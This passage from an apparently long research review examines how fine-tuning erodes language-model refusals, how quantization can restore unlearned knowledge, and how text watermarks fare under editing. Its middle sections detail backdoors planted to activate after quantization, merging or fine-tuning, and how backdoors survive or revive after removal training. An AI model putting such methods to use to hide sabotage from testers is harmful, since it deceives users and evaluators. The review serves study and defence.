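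A further test supports the first condition. The researchers rewrote the same 100 instructions and answers in four ways. Before training, the model refused the four sets of rewrites 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. Average harm scores after training were higher for the sets it had refused more often, at 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively.

Wang and colleagues then tried to show that the damage comes from learning to answer, not from the instructions' strange wording. They kept the rewritten instructions and trained the model to refuse them. Attack success fell to zero, as their theory predicts, but the model no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When every training answer was the same refusal, the model gave that refusal to all 520 harmful requests and all 200 harmless ones. When the training answers included 154 different refusals, it still refused 66.5% of the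 harmless requests, compared with 3.0% before training.

A model like that would get a perfect safety score whether or not the theory was right, so Wang and colleagues report the control as unresolved. They suggest repeating it with refusals as varied as the ordinary answers.

### Conflicting results on mathematics problems

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned two models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that contains nothing resembling a harmful request. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B had attack success rates of 34% to 39% on three safety tests, and Gemma 2 2B had rates of 39% to 46%. Training Llama on medical questions or general instructions gave similar rates. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured safety only at the end of training on these harmless data sets, so the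 rates could have peaked earlier or still been rising.

Wang and colleagues also used LoRA, but measured an attack success rate of only 3% after training on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The amount of training and the choice of model are more likely reasons for the low rate than a lenient judge, because phrase-matching tends to exaggerate attack success. There is also some doubt about the higher figures, because the *RefusalGuard* paper defines exact match as stricter than accuracy, yet reports 83.5% exact match and 81.0% accuracy for Llama on GSM8K, which is impossible under that definition.

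Other ordinary data sets have also done little damage. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 3B model on unaltered Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate was 4% after 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues, who described the narrow safety basin, report that 2.4% of Llama 2's answers were harmful after ten epochs on 1,000 harmless examples.

These results are far below the 85.7% that Guo and colleagues saw after 100 examples. Part of the difference may be due to LoRA, which they found reduced early damage, though the protection weakened with more data. Some of their models also got their safety training from the researchers' own data set, which may be less thorough than a commercial developer's.

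Adding GSM8K problems also did not reliably lower attack success. When Wang and colleagues added 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 of them to the 1,000 rewritten instructions, attack success went from 94% without them to 86%, 81%, 95% and 56%, respectively. The trend appears to reverse twice, but the paper gives only one result for each mixture, so we can't tell how much of this pattern is chance.

### Safer, or only more reluctant?

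In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) aimed to strengthen refusals. They collected 64 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that produced harmful answers only some of the time. They then trained the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.

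Attack success on new jailbreak prompts fell from 11.5% to 2–3%. But on two sets of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as role-play with an innocent purpose, refusals rose from about 20% to 74–84%. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32–36%.

A simple calculation shows how much of the improvement could come from reluctance alone. Suppose the training turned answers into refusals at the same rate for all jailbreak-shaped prompts, harmful or not. The new attack success rate would then be

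a × (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀)

where a is the original attack success rate, and r₀ and r₁ are the refusal rates on harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts before and after training. The table compares this prediction with the measured results for the 8B model, using harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection.

| Training prompts | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts | Attack success predicted from reluctance | Attack success measured |
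|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Hardest half | 83.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Random half | 78.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 49.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 30.0% | 10.4% | 7.9% |

For the models trained only on jailbreaks, reluctance predicts almost exactly the attack success that Gupta and colleagues measured. These models give fewer harmful answers, which is a gain if misuse is the only concern, but there is little sign that they got better at recognising harm.

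The models in the last two rows also trained on an equal number of harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts with helpful answers. Their attack success is higher, but about 2.5 points lower than reluctance would predict, so they learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart somewhat better. The same difference is larger in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its attack success was 1.1% with the hardest half alone, compared with a predicted 2.3%, and 3.4% with harmless prompts added, compared with a predicted 7.9%.

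Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing models on attack success alone. They saved a checkpoint after every 50 prompts but report only one for each of these models. An earlier checkpoint might have kept much of the protection with far less over-refusal.

### Another dip after training on a model's own answers

As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained the same models on plain harmless prompts paired with the models' own answers, much as Fraser and colleagues had done. They report two checkpoints for this control, which makes three points including the original model. The results for Llama 3.2 3B are:

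| Harmless prompts used in training | Attack success, jailbreak prompts | Attack success, plainly harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| About 1,240 | 11.8% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| About 2,490 | 15.7% | 16.6% | 15.2% |

During fine-tuning on harmless data, attack success fell and then rose partway back with jailbreak prompts, but rose throughout with plainly harmful prompts. At the middle checkpoint, the model would therefore have looked safer than before fine-tuning if tested with jailbreak prompts, and less safe if tested with plainly harmful ones. Greater reluctance doesn't explain the dip, because by the same calculation it would have lowered attack success only to 19.3%.

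The dip resembles the one that Fraser and colleagues saw after one epoch of training on Llama's own answers, but the evidence for it is weak. Gupta and colleagues used a single seed, and their 8B model showed no dip. Its attack success rate on jailbreak prompts rose from 11.5% to 12.8% and then 13.6%. Testing the other saved checkpoints and repeating the training with more seeds would show whether the dip is real.

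## Can a routine change activate a backdoor or restore removed knowledge?

Yes, both can happen. Quantizing a model can bring back knowledge that its developer trained it to forget. Someone can also publish a model that passes safety tests and misbehaves only after a user compresses or fine-tunes it. Training meant to remove a backdoor usually weakens it, but a little further training can often revive it. There is much less evidence that removal training makes a backdoor stronger.

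### How rounding can erase a correction

Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book or a person's private details. Developers usually keep the changes to the weights small, because large ones would damage the model's other knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, point out that three popular unlearning tests use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B at up to 0.0003. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step.)

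Quantization may undo unlearning when the weight changes are small enough to be lost in rounding. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the owner then quantizes the model to 4 bits with a rounding step of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, the step is 16 times smaller, or 0.00625. The two values then round to 0.51875 and 0.5375, and most of the change survives.

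A small change can also survive 4-bit rounding if the weight happens to lie near a boundary. Moving from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the boundary at 0.55 and turns 0.5 into 0.6. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.02 crosses one about 20% of the time, and rounding then makes the change five times as large. The compressed model gets a patchy, exaggerated version of the correction. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures how much gets through as

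share surviving = (edited weights whose rounded value changed) / (all edited weights)

### How much knowledge came back

Zhang and colleagues made models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels using two basic methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign the text a lower probability, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as an example of a bad answer. On their own, these methods severely damaged the model's other knowledge, so the researchers also combined each with two kinds of protection: further training on related material that the model should keep, and a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that material.

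With protection, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
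| NPO, with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Someone who tested only the full-precision and 8-bit versions would have concluded the unlearning had worked. The retrained model barely changed at 4 bits, so quantization was not creating knowledge the weights had never held.

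If rounding during quantization erases the correction, it should also erase the side effects, and the results support this. Gradient ascent with the penalty had cut the model's score to 33.7 on related material it was supposed to keep. Quantizing to 4 bits raised that score to 51.3, almost the same as the quantized original's 50.5. AWQ and GPTQ, which choose their rounding more carefully, restored about as much of the news articles as plain rounding did.

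Zhang and colleagues did not test 2-bit models because models usually perform very badly at that level. Recovery would presumably fall again at 2 bits, since a model that can barely produce coherent text can't reproduce a novel. Recovery would then be highest at moderate compression, which is what people use.

Later studies suggest that recovery is common but not universal. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), one score for NPO was 2.10 at full precision, 2.12 at 8 bits and 30.30 at 4 bits. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) quantized 150 unlearned models to 4 bits and counted both recovery and destruction of knowledge. Scores on some measures of memorised text fell in many of the models.

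### Making the correction survive

Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. NPO with further training then scored 0.0 for reciting the novels at 4 bits, down from 66.0. The results were less convincing for questions about the books. NPO with the penalty scored 36.9 at 4 bits, almost the same as the 36.8 scored by the quantized original, which had never unlearned anything. In one version, the larger changes also lowered a score for truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2.

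Two methods from 2026 also concentrate the changes. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues freeze the original weights and make the unlearning changes in a small set of added weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* edits selected layers and reports that more of its edits survive rounding than when changes are spread over the whole model. Surviving edits show only that the correction is still present in the compressed weights, so the compressed model still has to be tested to see whether it has forgotten anything.

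### Behaviour planted to appear after compression

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which turns many different full-precision models into the same compressed model. A model that behaves well at full precision may therefore misbehave once compressed. An attacker can publish such a model, and users activate the hidden behaviour when they quantize it on their own computers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described this threat before large language models were in wide use.

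*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that quantization can activate a backdoor in language models that write code. The original Phi-2 produced secure code in 78.2% of tests. The altered version did so in 98.0% at full precision but only 18.5% at 8 bits, while its score on a test of coding ability fell only from 48.7 to 43.6. A customer comparing the security of the two models at full precision, as published, would have chosen the compromised one. Although unlearning had survived 8-bit quantization, the same precision did not prevent the backdoor from activating.

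*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to nine GGUF formats. The largest gap between the full-precision and compressed versions was 88.7 percentage points, for insecure code. In Kadadekar's tests, ordinary models compressed to GGUF formats with more than four bits per weight kept their refusals almost intact, so the fact that a format causes little accidental damage is weak evidence that it is safe from sabotage.

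Several kinds of change can also activate a planted behaviour in the same model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested quantization, pruning and merging, which combines the weights of two models. They tested 156 combinations of four models, three planted behaviours and 13 ways of changing the weights. The planted behaviour appeared in at most 6% of answers before the change, and in at least 20% afterwards in 137 of the combinations. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a planted behaviour answered 6% of harmful requests before quantization, about the same as the original model's 7%. It answered 76% after one kind of 4-bit quantization, but only 11% after another, GGUF's Q4_K_M.

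Some of these effects increase and then decrease as the change gets stronger. One version of Llama was trained to mention McDonald's after being modified. When quantized with GPTQ, it did so in 3% of answers at 8 bits, 16% at 4 bits, 99% at 3 bits and 59% at 2 bits. The 4-bit figure rose to between 82% and 95% when the researchers used different sample text for the rounding. The drop at 2 bits might mean only that the model was writing less coherently.

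Merging had a non-monotonic effect. The word appeared in 1% of answers when the compromised model was used alone, in 61% when it supplied 80% of the mixture, and in all of them when it supplied only 20%. Someone could therefore test both parent models, find nothing wrong with either, and still get a compromised model by combining them.

### Behaviour planted to appear after fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmless fine-tuning can also activate planted behaviour. Before this fine-tuning, the altered Llama 3.2 3B answered 3.1% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on one of four ordinary datasets, it answered between 55.5% and 94.7%. The same training raised the unaltered model's rate from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%, so the attack accounts for only part of the altered model's increase.

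They also planted an advertising phrase in a smaller model and varied the user's learning rate. The table gives the share of answers containing the phrase, averaged over five repeats.

| Learning rate | Medical data | Coding data | Mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.00005 | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

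The reversal appears with all three datasets, and the differences are far larger than the variation between repeats. The researchers measured it by searching for the phrase, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. At the highest rate, the larger updates may have overwritten the planted behaviour or damaged the model's writing, and the phrase count doesn't show which.

The peak is at the learning rate used in the main experiments, whose settings resemble the defaults in popular Hugging Face training software. A tester who doubled the rate to make the test tougher would have seen the phrase in almost no answers. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to such choices, but the phrase appeared in at most 4.8% of answers at the other three learning rates in the table. The attack is still a concern if most users keep the default.

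In a preliminary experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could activate their model too, although they had designed it for other changes.

### Why deliberate failures are different

When ordinary compression weakens refusals, nobody has chosen which formats will fail, so testing a varied set of models and formats gives some idea of how often it happens. An attacker, however, can find out which tests are customary and make a model fail under a condition they don't cover. If the attacker designed the model to pass at full precision, twenty good results at full precision are no evidence about how the 4-bit version will behave.

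The attacker also chooses what behaviour the backdoor triggers. A standard safety test would catch a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, but few testers would search a model's answers for advertisements.

The most direct precaution is to test the model after its last change, in the form people will use, and to test it again if it is changed later. Gloaguen and colleagues say the behaviour they planted emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a user who knows about the risk could catch it early.

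### Adding noise before quantization

A user can try to disrupt planted behaviour by adding random noise to the weights before quantizing them. The noise pushes some weights across rounding boundaries, so the quantized model differs from the one the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their altered Phi-2, and the results below are for the 8-bit version.

| Noise (σ) | Secure code | Coding ability |
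|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 43.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0 |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8 |

Security rises with noise throughout, while coding ability improves slightly with moderate noise and then collapses. A tester who looked only at the security column would therefore choose the strongest noise and get a model that can hardly program. The useful setting is σ = 0.001, at least for this model, attack and format. In the safety-basin experiments, that was also about the most noise Qwen 2.5 7B could take without losing refusals, so an amount of noise that repairs one model might harm another. Egashira and colleagues warn that the effects beyond benchmark scores are unknown.

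Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding noise or quantizing as a low-compute way for testers to expose planted behaviour that is designed to appear after fine-tuning. If this works, noise that disables one kind of planted behaviour could activate another, so a user who adds noise as a defence still has to test the result.

### What removal does to a backdoor

A conventional backdoor activates when a trigger appears in the prompt. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training data to plant backdoors that made models give harmful answers. Some backdoors used one fixed sentence as the trigger, and others used wording that varied to fit each prompt. The researchers then gave the models three passes of safety training on a public dataset from Anthropic. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the safety training.

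| Data poisoned | Varied trigger | Fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% → 22% | 50% → 26% |
| 3% | 46% → 35% | 58% → 37% |
| 4% | 49% → 35% | 61% → 43% |
| 5% | 57% → 47% | 64% → 44% |

Safety training weakened every backdoor but removed none. Fixed triggers lost 18 to 24 points and varied triggers only 7 to 14, though both ended at similar levels. Pathmanathan and colleagues call the two kinds equally resilient, which fits the final levels but not the size of the losses.

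Removal is difficult partly because a backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so training on more ordinary examples does little to change the weights behind the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that models often stay in a "backdoor region" during such training. *PBP* (2024) reports that malware classifiers returned to their backdoored behaviour even when all the training data was clean. Its remedy is to add noise to the weights before training, so that the model has to relearn more. Plain fine-tuning can still help. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), harmless training weakened backdoors that made a model reproduce malicious code.

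Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, can weaken a backdoor, but backdoors designed to survive it can still pass to the student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used clean data to distill teachers carrying six older kinds of backdoor, which were not built to survive distillation. The triggers worked up to 93.3% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% of the time in the students. With backdoors that were built to survive distillation, the trigger worked up to about 60% of the time in students.

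Some of the new results show a general loss of safety instead of a surviving backdoor. One Qwen student gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A Mistral student did so 20.7% of the time with the trigger and 21.1% without, so the trigger had no effect. The evidence is clearer for a harmless backdoor that made models answer in French. They did so in 49.7% to 68.6% of cases with the trigger and in at most 3.3% without it.

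### Revival and strengthening

A backdoor that seems to have been removed may be easy to restore. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that backdoors returned when cleaned models were retrained for a few epochs. Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire it in the same way when given the same retraining, which suggests that the cleaned models still contained part of the original backdoor rather than learning a new one.

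*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that read images. After older defences, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored the backdoor's high success rate. The paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, slowed the recovery considerably. In both studies, reviving the backdoor took further training aimed at it, so they don't show that an ordinary user would revive one by accident.

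A defender can also remove one backdoor and leave another in place. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied search systems with a hidden backdoor. The defender planted a second backdoor over the original, then removed the second. The second backdoor worked 100% of the time after planting and 0% after removal, but the original survived.

The best-known evidence that trying to remove a backdoor can strengthen it comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. Adversarial training taught their models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on near misses and still misbehaved on the real trigger. This made the backdoor harder to find, which is different from making it work more often. The largest measured increases in bad behaviour come from Gloaguen and colleagues' models. Fine-tuning on clean data is a standard way to remove backdoors, but it activated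 the planted behaviour in those models with some datasets and training settings. The researchers had built the models to respond to fine-tuning in this way, so the result is weak evidence that attempted removal strengthens ordinary backdoors.

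## Can editing a text strengthen its watermark?

Yes, but in the clearest cases the editor is itself a watermarked model. Ordinary paraphrasing weakens a watermark, and repeated paraphrasing weakens it further. Under the usual detection formula, a long rewrite can score higher than the original, although paraphrasing models tend to shorten texts. Making a model's word choice more random also strengthens many watermarks, but it usually makes the text somewhat worse.

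### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known text watermark. Before the model picks each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and a secret key, and uses it to mark a share γ of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as "green". It then adds a small bonus, δ, to the model's score for each green token, and the model picks as usual. The green list changes from token to token, so readers don't notice a favoured set of words.

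The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g the number that are green and γ the share expected by chance. The top line is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that surplus in ordinary text.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 90 of a text's 200 tokens are green. We would expect 50 by chance, so the surplus is 40. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. A common cutoff is 4, and ordinary text should score above that fewer than 3 times in 100,000, according to *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023).

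Now suppose a rewrite lowers the green share from 45% to 40% but doubles the length. The new text has 160 green tokens out of 400, a surplus of 60 with a standard deviation of 8.7, so z rises to 6.9. The signal is weaker per word and stronger overall. If p is the green share, the same formula becomes

z = (p − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

The surplus share fell from 20 points to 15, so the rewrite must be (20/15)², or about 1.8, times as long as the original for its watermark to be equally detectable.

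If an editor without the key adds 200 tokens, about 50 of them will be green by chance. That gives 140 green tokens out of 400 and lowers z to 4.6. Reaching 160 green tokens without changing the original text would require 35% of the added tokens to be green. To do that, the editor would have to reuse phrases from the original or use a model with the same watermark. The formula therefore predicts a rise in z from 6.5 to 6.9 that ordinary paraphrasing is unlikely to produce.

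### What paraphrasing does

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model rewrite watermarked text. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and unedited text gave one above 0.999. After paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 by 600.

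They also calculated how much text a detector needs:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

Here ε is the proportional excess of green tokens over chance. With γ at 0.25 and a cutoff of 4, a text that is 40% green (ε = 0.6) needs about 133 tokens to be detected, and one that is 30% green (ε = 0.2) needs 1,200. Detection therefore recovers as the text gets longer, but this is not a reversal, because at any given length the paraphrase is still harder to detect than unedited text. GPT-3.5 also sometimes cut long texts by more than half, which removed further evidence of the watermark.

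Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, tested up to eight successive paraphrases of 1,500-token texts. The table gives the reported AUC as a percentage.

| Detector and paraphrasing model | 1 paraphrase | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, Mistral | 74.2 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| z-score, Qwen2 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 66.8 |
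| z-score, Gemma | 56.5 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| New detector, Mistral | 96.1 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 91.2 |

The first paraphrase caused most of the watermark's weakening, and the z-score fell after almost every later one. The one rise, from 53.25 to 53.30 between Gemma's fifth and sixth paraphrases, amounts to one more correct decision among 2,000 texts.

The new detector looks for stretches where green tokens are still concentrated, which averaging over a whole document hides. It also looks for patterns that stay stable when it paraphrases the text again. A better detector can thus recover much of the lost performance without the watermark becoming stronger.

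The z-score results in this study look much worse than those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, even though the texts are longer. This is probably partly because the watermark is weaker, with a bonus of 1.5 instead of 2. The two studies may also use different measures. All the z-score results that Mansouri and colleagues give to two decimals are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if they came from counting right and wrong decisions on 2,000 texts. In that case, they show accuracy at a fixed cutoff, which can be much lower than a true AUC.

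### Does a stronger watermark lose less?

In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) reported a "monotone relationship" between a watermark's strength and its losses when the text is edited. They watermarked 1,000 answers about images in four ways, then replaced up to five words per answer with synonyms or paraphrased the whole answer.

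| Method | Average strength | Fall in detector score, synonyms | Fall in AUC, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.000 | 0.1758 | 0.0036 |
| Based on relevance | 1.860 | 0.1722 | 0.0042 |
| Based on uncertainty | 0.902 | 0.1939 | 0.0125 |
| Combined | 0.812 | 0.2400 | 0.0093 |

Weaker watermarks generally lost more, but neither column is strictly monotone. The strongest watermark lost slightly more than the next strongest with synonyms, and the weakest lost less than the next weakest with paraphrases. These exceptions aren't good evidence of reversals, because the four methods distribute their strength differently across the words and so don't form a single scale. Finding the shape of the curve would require testing one method at several strengths with the same edits. The study also varies the strength of the watermark, not the edit, so it can't show whether a heavier edit ever does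 less damage.

### Rewriting with a watermarked model

Rewriting a text with a model that watermarks its output can strengthen the text's watermark signal. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues rewrote human-written text this way in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). In a passage from *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge's "more of gravy than of grave" became "more of gristle than of flesh". A signal at least as strong as the one in the rewritten passage would appear by chance in about 1.7 of every 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

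This shows that editing can add a watermark to text that had none, but not that it can strengthen an existing one. If a paraphrase has diluted a watermark, the formula predicts that a rewrite with the same key will raise the green share again, and that a longer rewrite could score higher than the original. These predictions still need a direct test.

Fernandez and colleagues also found an apparent reversal with document length. They measured evidence of the watermark as −log₁₀ p, so a value of 4 means a p-value of 1 in 10,000. When the model rewrote whole documents of 500, 1,500, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens at once, the evidence was 19.3, 49.5, 56.8 and 24.9. They attribute the drop at 4,000 tokens to summarising. But those rewrites kept about 70% of the original length, or roughly 2,800 tokens, while rewrites of the 2,500-token documents had only about 1,950, so the signal per token must have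 fallen as well.

Each average covers only five texts, so the peak might be due to chance. Rewriting in sections of 500 tokens removed the peak, giving values of 19.3, 148.8, 195.5 and 198.3. Even the weakest result here is far beyond any normal cutoff, so the reversal would not have caused a missed detection.

### Two watermarks in one work

Rewriting a text to add a second watermark with a different key should not strengthen the first. The rewriting replaces tokens that carried the first signal, and the new green tokens are green under the first key only as often as chance would predict. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Overlap* that when a text carries two watermarks, one usually grows weaker as the other becomes easier to detect.

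There were a few small exceptions when a model translated text into French and back. In one, the detector found the first watermark in 32.9% of texts when the translation added no second watermark, and in 34.1% when it did. Luo and colleagues suggest that two similar green lists can reinforce each other, and they count this as a failure because the detector can no longer tell which company's model wrote the text. The 1.2-point rise could easily be chance, and both rates are far below the 95.4% detected before translation.

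Image watermarks coexist more easily. Many of them hide a short message in the pixels, and their accuracy is the share of the message's bits that a decoder reads correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), two watermarks in one image remained readable, with accuracies between 0.981 and 0.997 depending on the order in which they were added. *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) found that some pairs conflict. One watermark's accuracy fell to 0.723 after a second watermark was added, but stayed at 0.988 when the second was designed to coexist with it.

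*WARP* (2026) found that, for most image watermarking methods, applying the same method again with a random message effectively removed the first watermark. The new message overwrites the old one in the same part of the image, whereas repeating a text key adds to the existing count.

### Temperature

Temperature has a more consistent effect. Raising it brings the probabilities of the possible next words closer together, so the green bonus changes the model's choice more often. When one word is almost certain, the bonus rarely changes the choice. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green word's odds by about 7.4. If a green word and a non-green word are equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the green word starts at 0.1%, it rises only to 0.7%.

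*I Know You Did Not Write That!* (2023) measured this at five temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1.2, the average z-score of the green-list watermark rose steadily from 8.02 to 11.24. *TIDEmark* (2026) watermarked computer code, and its new method's detection rate rose from 9.6% at a temperature of 0.3 to 39.4% at 0.6. The code's similarity score fell only from 57.1 to 56.8, while an older method's score fell by 4.5 points over the same range.

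The effect also appears when a watermarked model edits human text. Fernandez and colleagues used such a model to rewrite Wikipedia articles. When they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2, the watermark evidence grew from 1.8 to 8.1 in English and from 1.4 to 23.7 in Russian. The similarity between original and rewrite fell slightly in English, from 0.960 to 0.946, and more in Russian, from 0.908 to 0.836.

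Some of the gain in detection can come from broken output. When a small Llama model rewrote programs, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the detection rate from 3% to 72%. But the share of programs that still worked fell from 59% to 16%, and the detection rate among the working programs was only 29%. Fernandez and colleagues explain that broken programs often contain repeated text, which inflates the detection rate.

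Whether raising the temperature strengthens or weakens a watermark depends on the method. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) found that most watermarks became slightly stronger as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, but one that uses a neural network as its detector became weaker. The learned watermark in *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) also worked better at low temperatures, because it alters only the model's most likely words and a low temperature favours those. These are differences between methods, not reversals within a single method.

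The green-list method should have a real reversal at high temperatures if the software adds the bonus before applying the temperature, because a high temperature then shrinks the bonus too. For example, suppose a model always chooses between two words, one scoring 4 points higher than the other. Only one word is green at a time, each is green half the time, and the bonus is 2.

| Temperature | Share of green words |
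|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9% |
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 61.1% |
| 5 | 58.5% |
| 10 | 54.8% |

At very high temperatures the model chooses almost at random, and the share returns to 50%. The tests only went up to a temperature of 1.3, so they cover only the rising part of this curve. The falling part may matter little in practice, because real models write gibberish at such temperatures.

### Could noise reveal an image watermark?

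In stochastic resonance, a moderate amount of noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. *Noise and Function* (2016) illustrates this with words printed in a grey too faint to see. Randomly darkening the pixels pushes a larger share of the letters than of the background past the threshold of visibility, so the words appear in grainy form.

Suppose a sensor responds only to darkness above 10, the letters have a darkness of 8 and the background 5. Adding Gaussian noise gives these results:

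| Noise (σ) | Letter pixels visible | Background pixels visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 25.2% | 4.8% | 20.5 |
| 10 | 42.1% | 30.9% | 11.2 |
| 30 | 47.3% | 43.4% | 3.9 |

Nothing crosses the threshold when there is too little noise, and when there is too much, the background crosses it almost as often as the letters do. *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images* (2025) describes the same bell-shaped curve and applies the idea to neural networks that recognise images.

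Neither work tests a watermark, so resonance in image watermarks is only a prediction. It would require a threshold that hides part of the signal, as when rounding pixel values erases a faint mark. The noise would have to be added before the rounding, because it can't restore a mark that has already been erased. The green-list detector is a poor candidate for resonance because it counts every token and so discards no weak evidence that noise could restore.

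*Temperature Matters* (Youbi Idrissi, Millunzi et al., 2025) reports something closer to a gain from random edits to text. Its watermark varies the temperature from token to token according to a key, and the detector averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens under those temperatures. The paper describes the separation from human text as "even more accentuated" after another language model replaced 30% of the tokens, but gives no figure for the increase. The replacement model tends to pick predictable words, which could raise the average probability of any text. Making the same replacements in human text would show whether the watermark had become easier to detect.

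### When human text scores higher

An edit that raises the scores of watermarked and human text alike doesn't improve detection, so a test also has to edit text without the watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) included this control for a different text watermark. Paraphrasing reduced detection to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark.

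Repetition can cause false alarms. If a human text of 200 tokens has exactly 50 green ones, the number expected by chance, z is zero. Suppose the author then adds ten copies of a ten-token sentence with six green tokens, a count that about one in 50 such sentences would reach. The text now has 110 green tokens out of 300, and z is 4.7, above the usual cutoff. If the detector counts each repeated sequence only once, z is 0.6.

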